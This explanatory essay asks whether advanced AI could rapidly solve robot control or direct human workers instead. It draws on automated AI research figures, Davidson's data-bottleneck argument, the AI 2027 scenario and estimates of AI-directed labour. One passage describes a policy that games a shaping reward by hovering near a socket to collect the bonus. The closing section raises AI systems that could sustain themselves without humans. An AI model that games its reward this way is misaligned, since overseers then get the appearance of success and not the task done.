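# Could advanced AI speed up robotics, or direct human workers in place of robots?

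## What makes a robot work, and where automated research stands

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and, under the control of a program, moves parts of itself to do physical work. Factories have used robots since the 1960s, mostly for jobs in which the same part arrives in the same place every time, such as welding car bodies. People still do most jobs that vary from one attempt to the next, such as clearing a table or wiring a cabinet. People now ask whether AI could change that quickly, because AI companies hand a good part of their own research to AI systems, and systems that can do research on AI might be able to do it on robots too. Judging that idea requires knowing roughly how a robot does a job and how far research has been automated.

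### From the camera to the socket

A robot arm that has to push a plug into a wall socket might have one camera looking down on the scene and another on its wrist. Sensors measure the angle of each joint, and on better-equipped arms a force sensor in the wrist measures how hard the hand is pushing. Many times a second, these images and readings go to the policy, the program or neural network that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. The policy outputs a short list of numbers that might mean "hand two millimetres left, one millimetre forward". A simpler and faster controller converts those numbers into electric currents for the actuators, the parts that produce movement. An actuator is usually a motor with gears and a controller, and a typical arm has one in every joint.

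Before the plug touches the wall, the policy can correct an error when the next image arrives a moment later. Errors matter much more at contact. An error of a tenth of a degree at the shoulder of a 70-centimetre arm puts the hand more than a millimetre off, which can be enough for the pins to land on the plastic beside the holes. By then the plug and the gripper probably also block the wrist camera's view of the holes.

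When a robot arm pushes a plug against the plastic around the holes, the force is roughly the arm's stiffness times the distance the hand still has to go. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, aiming for a point 2 millimetres behind the plastic, presses with 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-kilogram bag. If it aims for a point 5 millimetres behind, it presses with 50 newtons, and the plug may tilt or slip in the grip. A person doing the same job presses lightly, slides the pins about until they catch the edge of the holes, and only then pushes. To copy this, a robot needs sensors for small forces, actuators that give way under pressure, and a policy that uses both. Gears multiply the motor's turning force, but their friction also masks small contact forces, so the current in the motor is a poor guide to what the hand is touching.

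### Two ways to train a policy

Engineers can write a policy by hand, which works well for a plug and a socket that never move. When the cable, the lighting and the socket's position all vary, they usually train a neural network instead.

In imitation learning, the network learns to copy recorded demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the task, often by teleoperation (control of a robot by a person, on site or at a distance), while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's commands at each moment. Training then adjusts the network until its outputs are close to the recorded commands. The simplest version minimises the sum of ‖π(o) − a‖² over all recorded moments, where o is the sensor readings, a is the person's command and π is the policy. Nobody has to define success in a formula, and a modest number of demonstrations can be enough for one task in one setting.

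The weaknesses follow from the method. A small error takes the arm to a position that no demonstrator ever visited, the next output is therefore worse, and the errors pile up. Squared error also rewards averaging. If half of the demonstrators steered around an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average of the two runs straight into it. (Newer methods avoid this by letting the network represent several possible movements and pick one.)

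Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy produces movements, a scoring rule assigns the result a reward, and training makes the movements that led to high rewards more likely. The aim is to maximize the expected total reward over an attempt. This can produce techniques that no demonstrator used, and it gives the policy practice at recovering from its own mistakes. But the reward is hard to design. If an arm learning to insert a plug earns a point only when the plug is fully in, an untrained policy will hardly ever earn one, so it has almost nothing to learn from. If engineers add a bonus for getting close, training may produce an arm that hovers next to the socket and collects the bonus.

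Training on a physical robot also takes a long time. A policy that needed a million ten-second attempts would occupy one arm for almost four months, not counting the time to pull the plug out again after each attempt. Simulation allows thousands of attempts in parallel, but a policy trained in simulation performs worse when it runs on a physical robot, a loss known as the sim-to-real gap. Many teams start with imitation to get a policy that succeeds sometimes, then use reinforcement learning to make it reliable.

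Both methods, in their plain form, yield a policy for one task. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is meant to handle many. It is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. Developers usually take a model already trained on internet images and text and train it further on robot demonstrations of many tasks. A VLA still learns largely by imitation, but it starts with a good deal of information about what words such as "plug", "socket" and "left" refer to, and a user can change the task by changing the instruction. Internet text and images contain much less information about how hard to press. Large networks also take longer to run, so a VLA commonly outputs a short sequence of movements at once, and the arm may be partway through it when the plug's pins hit the plastic.

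### What "solving robotics" can mean

People who say that AI will "solve robotics" may have any of several achievements in mind, and these would arrive by different routes.

The phrase can refer to control, meaning policies good enough that existing robots could do most of the tasks their bodies allow. That would be a software achievement. Once one arm has such a policy, every arm of the same model can have a copy within hours.

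Progress in robotics can also mean better bodies. No control policy can make a two-finger gripper thread a needle if its fingers are too thick and its actuators too coarse. Better hands, lighter actuators and sensors that cover the fingertips all have to be designed, manufactured and tested, and each additional hand costs about as much as the last.

Saying that robots "work" can also mean that there are enough of them to matter. A thousand perfect robots would change an economy very little. Much of the argument in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an essay from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, depends on numbers. The essay imagines a very large population of AI workers who are soon limited by their inability to act on the physical world. Without robots, it argues, AI progress loses its economic effect once an additional AI worker is no longer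 worth the chip it runs on. With robots that can build factories, solar panels and more robots, the stock of workers can grow through investment in a way the human workforce cannot.

Evidence for one of these achievements is often weak evidence for the others. A video of a robot folding shirts provides evidence about its control, but almost none about whether its hand will survive a year of folding or how many such hands a supplier can deliver by spring.

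### AI that does AI research

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers: choosing, running and interpreting experiments. Definitions vary. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development. Automated research already exists by that definition, but the report describes disagreement about its significance, with some observers seeing a path to full automation and others an ordinary extension of existing software tools. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a far stricter definition, which requires systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, from framing the question to testing the finished model. No such system exists, but the forecasts about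 robots mostly assume one, or something close to it.

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothesised period of accelerating AI progress in which AI improves AI software without needing more chips. "Software" here covers training methods, network designs, data and the programs around a model. When AI systems find a better algorithm, the same chips can run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, which then find the next improvement sooner. But researchers pick the easy improvements first, so later ones are harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research, which Eth and Davidson label r. Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research done so far doubles.

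A simplified model, in which research speed is proportional to software quality, shows why it matters whether r is above 1. If r were 1.2, for example, each doubling of total research would take about 13 percent less time than the one before, and progress would accelerate. If r were 0.8, each doubling would take about 15 percent longer than the one before, and the feedback loop would weaken. Eth and Davidson conclude from past rates of software progress, and the growth in research effort behind them, that r is probably above 1. Using the same kind of evidence, 80,000 Hours is slightly more cautious, saying that r could be below 1 but has a good chance of being above it.

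Even with r above 1, two obstacles remain that Eth and Davidson take seriously: a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months. They argue that better algorithms have in the past reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need, so both could keep getting shorter. They think dramatically better systems are possible within months. According to 80,000 Hours, Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the most likely result is three years of AI progress in one, and that ten years in one is possible.

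Eth and Davidson write that a software intelligence explosion could be fast because physical production does not limit it. That plausibly applies to part of robot control, but it does not apply to actuators, which have to be manufactured.

### How much research AI does in late 2026

The first signs of progress in automated research came from benchmarks such as CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. *When AI builds itself*, by Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that success rates rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to the benchmark's ceiling fifteen months later. It adds that public benchmarks cannot show how much faster AI development itself has become. Measuring that requires evidence from inside AI laboratories, and the laboratories themselves supply most of it.

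In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which uses the research group Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5.

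That is a steep rise for six months, but the figure is Anthropic's own, derived from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company concedes that no standard method exists and that using AI to grade AI's work carries a risk. The share of tasks also doesn't measure how much faster research goes, because a laboratory could hand over a quarter of its work and gain rather little speed if the remaining tasks are the slow ones.

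OpenAI made a comparable claim two weeks earlier in *Research acceleration* (2026), announcing that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, though this measures running time rather than useful output.

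The less favorable figures in the same document are probably more informative. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot, and it expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such metrics.

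METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published the closest thing to an outside check on 5 November 2026, after spending eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Its central estimate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at as much as twelvefold. It also found, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, that AI could not yet make highly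 significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of model training.

This is better evidence than a company's index, but outsiders have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The underlying index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real gain. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify and promised the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

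So AI speeds up AI research a good deal, at least at one laboratory, though people still direct the work. None of these figures measures robotics. They cover experiments that are programs run on computer chips, and an agent can start a hundred of those in a morning. AI agents have begun to work with robots as well. Anthropic, for example, has had Claude write programs for a robot dog. But experiments with robots also involve a machine that has to move and sometimes falls over.

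The most optimistic forecasters think robot control is mainly a software problem, so AI able to do research would solve it soon. Others add that a shortage of robots need not delay physical work, because AI could instruct people to do it until enough robots exist. Sceptics reply that progress in robotics is limited by the time needed for physical experiments, parts deliveries and factory building, which intelligence can only partly shorten.

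## The case that AI researchers would soon solve robot control

People give two arguments for expecting that very capable AI would soon have robots doing ordinary work. The first is that the AI could control the robots itself, as a person does by remote control, without any robotics research first. The second is that AI researchers would invent a far better learning method, which would let robots learn physical work from a modest amount of data. The arguments rest on different assumptions, so one could fail while the other holds.

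### An AI at the controls

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work people can do at a competitive cost. He doesn't think current systems are close to it. But he argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote jobs already require the same skills. Between them, animators and mechanical engineers need spatial reasoning, real-time control, a good sense of how objects will behave, and the ability to keep learning on the job. Binder thinks a system with all these skills would lack only the actuators to do physical work.

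His precedent is teleoperation. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and others have since built structures underwater and performed surgery the same way. Remote control stayed rare because it paid only where a person could not be present. If AI replaced the person at the console, Binder argues, general-purpose machines would become worth building. (He also thinks that present hardware is good enough, which is a much more contested claim.)

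Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that automated researchers would still need slow and expensive physical trials to find out whether a new robot algorithm worked. A reader replied in the comments that AIs could just pilot the robots instead of doing research on them. The commenter said that people get good at an unfamiliar teleoperated robot after "hours not years" of practice, and that if AIs couldn't do substantially better than people, it wouldn't count as an intelligence explosion. The commenter claims no expertise in the hardware, and the main evidence is a half-remembered video, probably ten or more years old, of a teleoperated robot tidying a house.

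Operating a robot from a console is a remote job, so an AI that can do every remote job can do that one. This argument is close to true by definition, which makes its conclusion hard to deny but also means it doesn't show when AI will be able to control robots. AI laboratories are currently automating software research, and an AI could be superb at that and still be clumsy at operating a robot.

The operator also had decades of experience using their hands before those few hours of practice. A novice at a console has to learn which control moves which joint, but already knows that a plug will tilt if pushed off-centre. An AI trained on text and images has read about this but never felt it. Whether it could learn to use the console in hours depends on how much of that background it can get from reading and watching, and nobody can work that out from the definition of AGI.

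*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*, an essay on the LessWrong forum that develops the same argument, says the hardest case is work that needs dexterity and quick, fine control of motion and force. The large models that supply the judgement run too slowly for this work, and doing it well also takes a detailed understanding of how the actuator behaves. The essay treats neither obstacle as clearly a hard limit, since speed may not be a problem for a model that runs many times faster than a person.

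Some rough numbers support that. People take about a fifth of a second to react to something they see, and in that time a gripper moving at 20 centimetres a second covers 4 centimetres. Operators cope by slowing down before contact and leaving the finest corrections to the arm's own controller. If a model took two seconds over each decision, the gripper would travel 40 centimetres between decisions at that speed, so it would have to move much more slowly. Faster models would reduce the problem. The model could also hand the last few centimetres to a small, fast policy, but a person or an AI would have to train that policy, so direct piloting would again require robotics research.

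### A better way to learn

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, does expect AI to do research first. His *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies to a common objection. According to the objection, today's learning algorithms need so much data that automating the economy would take millions of trajectories (records of someone doing a task from start to finish) for every job, and collecting those would take years or decades.

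Davidson accepts this about today's algorithms but doesn't expect anyone to use them to teach AI most jobs. In his scenario, AI first matches people at AI research. A software intelligence explosion then follows inside a data centre and produces, among other things, a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as a person. AI starts learning most of the economy's jobs only after that, when it needs about as much data per job as a human learner, or less.

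He sees four possible sources for such an algorithm. Training from scratch could become more efficient, though he is unsure that this alone would reach the human level. Models already learn much faster from material in their working context than from training, and he expects that ability to improve a great deal. AI could also generate practice material from a small amount of real data. Finally, a massive parallel search could find an algorithm outside current deep learning.

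All of this would happen on digital tasks, but Davidson argues that the result should also work on robots, and that people who doubt this confuse trained networks with the algorithms that train them. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero, DeepMind's algorithm for learning games by self-play, mastered both. Researchers developed the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images, audio and robot control. Similarly, human learning evolved for life on the savanna, yet people can learn string theory.

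Davidson's examples show that an algorithm can work in a new domain, but his argument requires one that stays *sample-efficient* there. AlphaZero learned each game by playing itself millions of times, inside a program that applied the rules perfectly and with very little computation. VLAs use Transformers and still need large numbers of robot demonstrations. Of his examples, only human learning clearly stays sample-efficient in a new domain, and it transferred from physical skills to abstract ones, whereas his argument requires transfer from abstract work to physical work. Animals spent hundreds of millions of years evolving to move through the physical world before any of them did mathematics. Much of what makes people quick to learn a manual job may be an innate product of that evolution, and an algorithm tuned on coding problems would not have it.

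Davidson would probably reply that AI companies, unlike evolution, would aim for transfer and measure it. He proposes that they develop a learning technique on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, then test it on very different ones, such as the game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and a government's antiquated IT systems. They would add a few physical tasks as a check, and repeat the process until they had a technique that transferred well. AI could also build virtual tasks that closely resemble physical ones. Davidson takes transfer between very different digital tasks as strong evidence that a technique can also transfer to physical work.

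That last gap could be much wider than the others. In both accounting software and World of Warcraft, a click does the same thing however hard the user presses, and a failed attempt breaks nothing. A robot pushing a plug into a socket has to use the right amount of force, and a failed attempt can damage either one. The physical checks are therefore the most important part of the procedure for robots, and also the slowest. Still, they would at least reveal that a technique doesn't transfer before anyone relied on it.

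### Where the sceptics part company

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published before Davidson's essay, collects several objections, and they hit his argument at different steps.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, doubts that the intelligence explosion would start so easily. AI research consists of many skills that people learn from experience, such as judging which experiments are worth running and keeping a huge computing cluster working, and much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads. He also thinks an automated researcher would probably be worst at producing entirely new paradigms. If he is right, AI laboratories might refine existing methods very quickly without ever reaching the human-level learner that the rest of the argument requires.

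Davidson concedes that a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. He also expects what he calls a paradigm tax. Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of posts and programs about it. A technique that an AI had just invented would have no such literature, so AI would have to write it, which would take time and computing power. But he would be surprised if such problems made the software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

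Another concession is that some improvements to algorithms help only when developers also train with more computing power and more data. If that is correct, I think it matters more than the tax.

Davidson notes that if progress would run half as fast with a fixed stock of chips, the estimate of r would also halve. An r of 1.2 would become 0.6, and the feedback loop would fade instead of accelerating. He writes that this could "very plausibly" block a software intelligence explosion, though he counts it as a shortage of computing power rather than data.

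Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, disputes the claim about sample efficiency itself. He suspects that models will need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories in every single field and skill". If he is right, researchers won't soon build a general learner, and every manual trade will need its own vast collection of recordings. Optimists reply that humans are a counterexample. Transformer notes that a teenager learns to drive in something like 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less than the self-driving company Waymo needed. That comparison leaves out the sixteen years or so the teenager has already spent seeing, moving and judging distances. But an AI would not start from nothing either, and Patel is extrapolating from the kind of algorithm that Davidson expects AI to replace.

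Sceptics also argue that the plan to stretch real data with synthetic data is circular. They say current models don't understand messy physical settings well enough to generate realistic examples of them, and won't until they have the data. This objection is strong against a plan that uses only synthetic data, but Davidson's plan includes some real recordings for each job. Its success therefore depends on how many recordings the AI needs and how quickly people could make them.

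### Three hundred years in four months

Davidson estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have 300 years' worth of experience within four months. This is right if a year means a working year, since 1,000 people working for a third of a year adds up to 333 years. At 40 hours a week, each person would record roughly 690 hours, and the combined 690,000 hours would amount to about 79 years of continuous footage.

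That figure is for one job. Covering a thousand jobs would take a million workers, which is presumably why Davidson makes it a condition that the whole world works together. A mishap that the average worker meets once in ten years would appear about 33 times in each job's footage. But the filming would last only four months, so it could miss the harvest, and it wouldn't show which welds crack two years later.

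For robots, the larger gap in the recordings is touch. Screens and cameras capture most of what an accountant sees and does, but an electrician's head camera doesn't record how hard the hands press. Until it tilts, a plug pushed against the plastic with 20 newtons looks much the same as one pushed with 50. The recordings also contain only images of human hands from a human's viewpoint, with no robot commands for imitation learning to copy.

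So for manual work, the calculation assumes that the AI can either infer forces from the way objects move and bend, or learn them by practising on a robot, as apprentices practise after watching for a while. If an AI needed 1,000 hours of practice, a hundred robot arms could complete them in ten hours, provided that hours spread across many arms teach as much as consecutive hours on one. Companies could also have workers wear force-sensing gloves to record this data. The lack of touch data therefore doesn't refute Davidson's argument, but it makes the new algorithm's task much harder, because 300 years of video doesn't include what an electrician feels while working.

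Reed doubts the timetable even if the recording goes well. He imagines every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wearing a camera, narrating the job and answering the AI's questions. He expects that it would take months of recordings just to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that learning to use this new kind of data would take more time. He thinks these delays would lengthen the takeoff by several years. Davidson could reply that an AI that learns as well as a person could handle messy recordings, as apprentices do messy workplaces. But Reed is right that the four months cover only the filming.

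Davidson's overall guess is more cautious than the calculation. He expects AI to learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion, not counting the time needed to build the robots. Some of the delay would come from companies that refuse to share the data that gives them an edge. He thinks AI companies could pay them large sums, or train a separate AI for each company that no competitor could use, and that once one firm in an industry had accepted, its rivals would find it hard to refuse.

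### How two scenarios use the assumption

The 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, puts dates on the fast view. It lists four milestones, from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to an AI much better than the best person at every cognitive task in December, and none concerns robots. In September the AI is closing the gap with people in learning efficiency, although it still uses about 4,000 times as much computing power as the human brain for the same result. Its successor, which arrives in November, has had no explicit training outside AI research but can quickly learn from easily available materials to outperform top experts in other fields.

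By mid-2028 this AI is planning factories and directing the people who build them, and by the end of the year those factories are making a million robots a month to its designs. *AI 2027* never presents robot control as a separate problem. The closest it comes to an explanation is a footnote that makes essentially Davidson's argument. In most professions the AI has only a few months of real-world experience, but it makes up for this by having read everything, reasoning at great length and learning faster than any person, so people stay ahead in some niche skills for only a short period.

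Scott Alexander, who worked on the AI 2027 scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that he is sceptical of its very fast automation, though he says he can object only on the basis of "vague heuristics". He doubts that industry could convert so quickly. American wartime planners took three years to get Ford's Willow Run plant producing a bomber an hour, while the scenario has superintelligences manage a comparable conversion in one year. He doesn't question whether the robots would do their jobs well.

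In 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They also limit robots. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on LessWrong, quotes the terms: participating countries let robot production grow no more than fourfold a year, the American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots, and a permit for one robot costs on the order of $200,000.

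The plan assumes that robots can do a great deal of valuable work by 2032, eight years before anyone builds a superintelligence, because otherwise nobody would pay $200,000 for permission to run one. This is a stronger assumption about robotics than the one in *AI 2027*, where mass production came after superintelligence and with its help. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that only 8 percent of Americans in the plan still have paid work by the mid-2030s, which is hard to imagine unless machines have taken over most manual jobs as well as office ones. Both scenarios show how much of a forecast can depend on robot control being easy, but neither is evidence that it will be.

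### What would settle it

Researchers could test direct piloting by giving a general model and a human novice the same unfamiliar robot, with the same cameras, controls and hours of practice. Both would then try jobs that neither had rehearsed, including some that depend on contact, such as fitting a plug. A model that kept up with the novice would confirm the argument, even if it fell well short of AGI in other ways. Failure by a current model would prove little, because Binder doesn't claim that current models can do every remote job. The argument would be damaged if an AI could handle nearly all other screen-based work, including software it had never seen, but still couldn't learn the robot's controls after weeks of trying. Running the robot at a quarter of its normal speed would show whether the AI failed only because it reacted too slowly.

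Researchers could test Davidson's argument before any intelligence explosion by taking a learning method developed entirely on digital tasks, leaving it unchanged, and counting the demonstrations and hours of robot time it needs to learn manual jobs. If robots need fewer demonstrations each time digital learning becomes more efficient, that would support Davidson's claim about transfer. If AI learns new software as quickly as a person does while robots still need thousands of demonstrations for each new task, the claim is probably wrong. Reed's doubt about new paradigms would gain support if heavily automated laboratories spent years refining the Transformer without finding a replacement.

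## The case that AI-directed people could stand in for robots

Even if robot control turns out to be as hard as the sceptics think, an AI could still get physical work done by giving people instructions in real time, which forecasters call AI-directed labour. The world has about eight billion people, most of whom have better hands than any robot. They usually lack the knowledge to do a given skilled job, but a very capable AI could supply it.

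### Carl Shulman's version

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, made this argument in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a June 2023 interview with Patel. Patel had asked whether existing robots were dexterous enough for much physical work. Shulman replied that robots are also scarce, since manufacturers produce only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, and that hands are among the most expensive parts to make. But he thinks workers spend much of a shift looking at things and deciding what to change, which an AI could do for them, and that factories don't pay them mainly for moving their hands. Someone with no training would wear a headset linked to a smartphone, and the AI would watch the work and coach each movement.

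Shulman expects two gains from this. Workers in poor countries could become about as productive as those in rich ones, which on what he calls a "naive view" would raise output five or ten times. AI would also take over office work, freeing the people who did it to do manual jobs. If hand movements make up about 10 percent of the work people do now, he argues, a rich country could expand its manual labour roughly tenfold.

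Shulman applied the idea to chip factories in a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. Chipmakers struggle to expand quickly partly because recruits need years of training and laying them off is painful if demand falls. If AI supplied the engineering skill, a company could hire almost anyone to do the physical work.

The 10 percent figure is an assumption, and the other 90 percent probably couldn't all become extra output. If a worker spent 10 percent of a shift moving things and another 10 percent walking and waiting for machines, an AI that eliminated everything else would raise output fivefold, not tenfold. Workers also often have to look at what they are doing as they move, such as when threading a small bolt.

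The comparison between countries is even weaker. A bus driver who moves from a poor country to a rich one can earn several times as much for the same driving. Much of the pay gap therefore reflects roads, machinery, institutions and what customers can afford, and AI instructions through a headset would change none of these quickly. Shulman says that his figure leaves out the time it takes to build tools for the workers.

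### The tenfold estimate

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar developed the argument further in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They think AI-directed labour would come before fully automated factories because it needs only cognitive advances. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and the AI would use the recordings to advise each person in real time, look for ways to run whole factories and industries better, and coordinate large projects by tracking everyone's progress and adjusting the plan.

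They estimate the resulting gain in physical output by multiplying three factors:

| Factor | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2x | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average; US labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour |
| Better-run organisations | about 3x | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm |
| More manual workers | about 2x | People leave office jobs for manual ones |

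The product is 12, which they round to about 10.

The factors aren't fully independent. Some firms are more productive because they employ better workers, so the second factor partly repeats the first. Multiplying the first factor by the third also assumes that former office workers would become twice as productive as today's average manual worker. If instruction only brought them up to today's average, the two factors together would give 3 rather than 4, and the total would be 9.

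Machines limit the gain too. In a standard textbook model, output is proportional to capital to the power of one third times labour to the power of two thirds. Tripling effective labour without adding machinery therefore multiplies output by only about 2.1. Multiplying that by 3 for better-run firms gives a total gain of about 6 times, or about 4 times if better-run firms only double output. Extra shifts would help in factories that now stand idle at night. But steel mills and chemical plants mostly run around the clock already, and without more steel and chemicals, other factories could make more goods only by using less material in each.

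The doubling of manual workers is most plausible in rich countries, where a large share of people work in offices. It can't happen where more than half of workers already do manual jobs. Some office workers would also rather live on savings or benefits than retrain as bricklayers.

### What instruction can change

The range of labourers' pay is weak evidence of how much instruction could improve their work, because someone earning $26 an hour may live in an expensive city or belong to a strong union. Measured output is better evidence. Davidson and Hadshar cite one study of mostly manual jobs in which a worker one standard deviation above the mean produces 1.2 times the average. If output follows a normal distribution, a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 times the average; in another study, the figure is 1.9.

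Only about one worker in 740 is that good. The estimate therefore holds only if instruction can make ordinary workers as productive as the very best, or slightly more so. Some of the best workers' advantage presumably comes from using better methods and making fewer mistakes, which an AI could teach. But some comes from strength, stamina, motivation and years of practice, and constant advice might well reduce motivation.

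For firms, Davidson and Hadshar use two standard deviations above the mean instead of three, because AI could improve planning much faster than it could replace equipment. The studies they cite then give a gain of 1.7 to 3.7 times, so their factor of 3 is towards the upper end. The adjustment is crude, because a firm that far above the mean may owe most of its lead to newer machines, and the size of the lead doesn't show how much of it is due to management.

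David Manheim argued that the estimate could instead be far too low, because assuming a normal distribution rules out a "fat tail" of workers who are many times better than average. He said that counts of dishes cooked or items assembled vary little, while outcomes such as profit vary enormously. He expected manual workers to differ greatly in consistency, quality and the ability to scale up production. Benjamin Todd replied that the studies he had seen mostly found normally distributed output, with clearly skewed distributions only in fairly elite knowledge work. Manheim conceded that he had no evidence of fat tails among manual workers, but doubted that they would show up in the data people collect.

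A footnote in Davidson and Hadshar's own essay gives him some support. It cites a study that measured performance in dollars and found that workers three standard deviations above the mean were worth 25 times as much as the median worker. If that applied to manual work, a factor of 2 would be very conservative. But AI direction could achieve such gains only if instruction could reproduce whatever made those workers exceptional. A machinist whose parts never fail inspection may have a routine that anyone could follow, or may hear that a cutting tool is wearing out before any instrument detects it. When a few workers far outperform the rest, the possible gain is larger, but it is also harder to know how much of it an AI could deliver. On present evidence, a severalfold increase seems easier to defend than a tenfold one.

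### A novice installs a socket

An electrician adding a socket to a kitchen wall first works out which circuit can take the extra load, which cable to use, and where pipes and other cables probably run behind the plaster. She switches off the power and checks that the wires are dead. Then she drills the holes, feeds the cable through, strips its ends, tightens them into the terminals, folds the stiff wires into the box and tests the result.

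An AI watching through a novice's head camera could do nearly all of the planning. It could pick out the right switch in the fuse box, refuse to continue until the novice had tested for voltage, check that each wire was in the correct terminal, and explain the reading on the meter. The novice wouldn't have to study the wiring regulations, since the AI would mention the few that applied to this kitchen.

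Hand work is harder for an AI to direct. An electrician can strip a wire without nicking the copper, and can feel whether a screw has gripped the wire or only pinched its insulation. A head camera doesn't record that feeling. Speech, at two or three words a second, is also too slow to correct a movement in progress, so a drill can slip before the AI finishes saying "stop". Better tools can make up for some of the skill a novice lacks. A preset stripper cuts to the right depth, and a torque screwdriver clicks when the screw is tight enough.

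Suppose the electrician spends half an hour on planning and testing and an hour and a half on hand work. A novice who planned and tested just as fast with the AI's help, but took three times as long over the hand work, would finish in five hours instead of two. The novice would be working at 40 percent of the electrician's speed on a job they couldn't otherwise do safely, and would have sped up by the tenth socket. The risk is that a poor connection passes the test and overheats six months later.

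AI instructions would help with jobs such as finding the fault in a stopped machine, where the hard part is knowing where to look. They would help much less with plastering, which takes a minute to describe but years to learn to do well. Only trials can show how much real workers would gain.

### Making goods and helping with research

People working under AI direction could help the robot transition in two different ways. One is to produce goods in bulk, including the first large batches of robots. Shulman gives the example of the car industry, which makes over 60 million vehicles a year. By weight, he says, the same plants could turn out a billion human-sized robots. The arithmetic works, since at a tonne and a half per car, that comes to 90 kilograms per robot. But a kilogram of robot hand is much harder to make than a kilogram of car door, and Shulman notes that high-end robots cost more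 per kilogram than cars. He and Scott Alexander both cite American industry in the Second World War as a precedent for converting the plants, though Shulman points out that it had no superhuman managers.

This role requires enormous numbers of people, so the difference between a fourfold and a tenfold gain matters a great deal. The gain happens only once, whatever its size, whereas Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Forethought therefore treats AI-directed labour as a first phase that reaches natural limits, after which further demand for physical work would drive companies to develop robots.

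People could also do the physical work for AI systems that do robotics research. An AI can design an experiment, but somebody has to assemble the new gripper, replace a stripped gear, record demonstrations and put the plug back on the table. These jobs need far fewer people. If resetting the plug took ten seconds after each of a million attempts, the total would be about 2,800 hours, or a week's work for 70 people, who would need little AI direction. Direction would matter more for skilled tasks, such as building a prototype from drawings that the AI finished an hour ago. A laboratory that can't find enough good technicians could use AI direction to train people on the job.

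So the research role doesn't depend on the tenfold estimate, and a few thousand competent people might be enough. It partly answers the objection that AI researchers couldn't run physical experiments. But it doesn't shorten the experiments. If a motor needs a thousand hours of testing, the test takes that long whoever sets it up.

### How many people would an AI still need?

If people can stand in for robots, an AI whose goal was to run an economy with very few people would still depend on them. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone she considers clearer than AGI, which is a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. She debated it with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, published in Asterisk magazine. She thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years, while his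 median estimate is fifty years.

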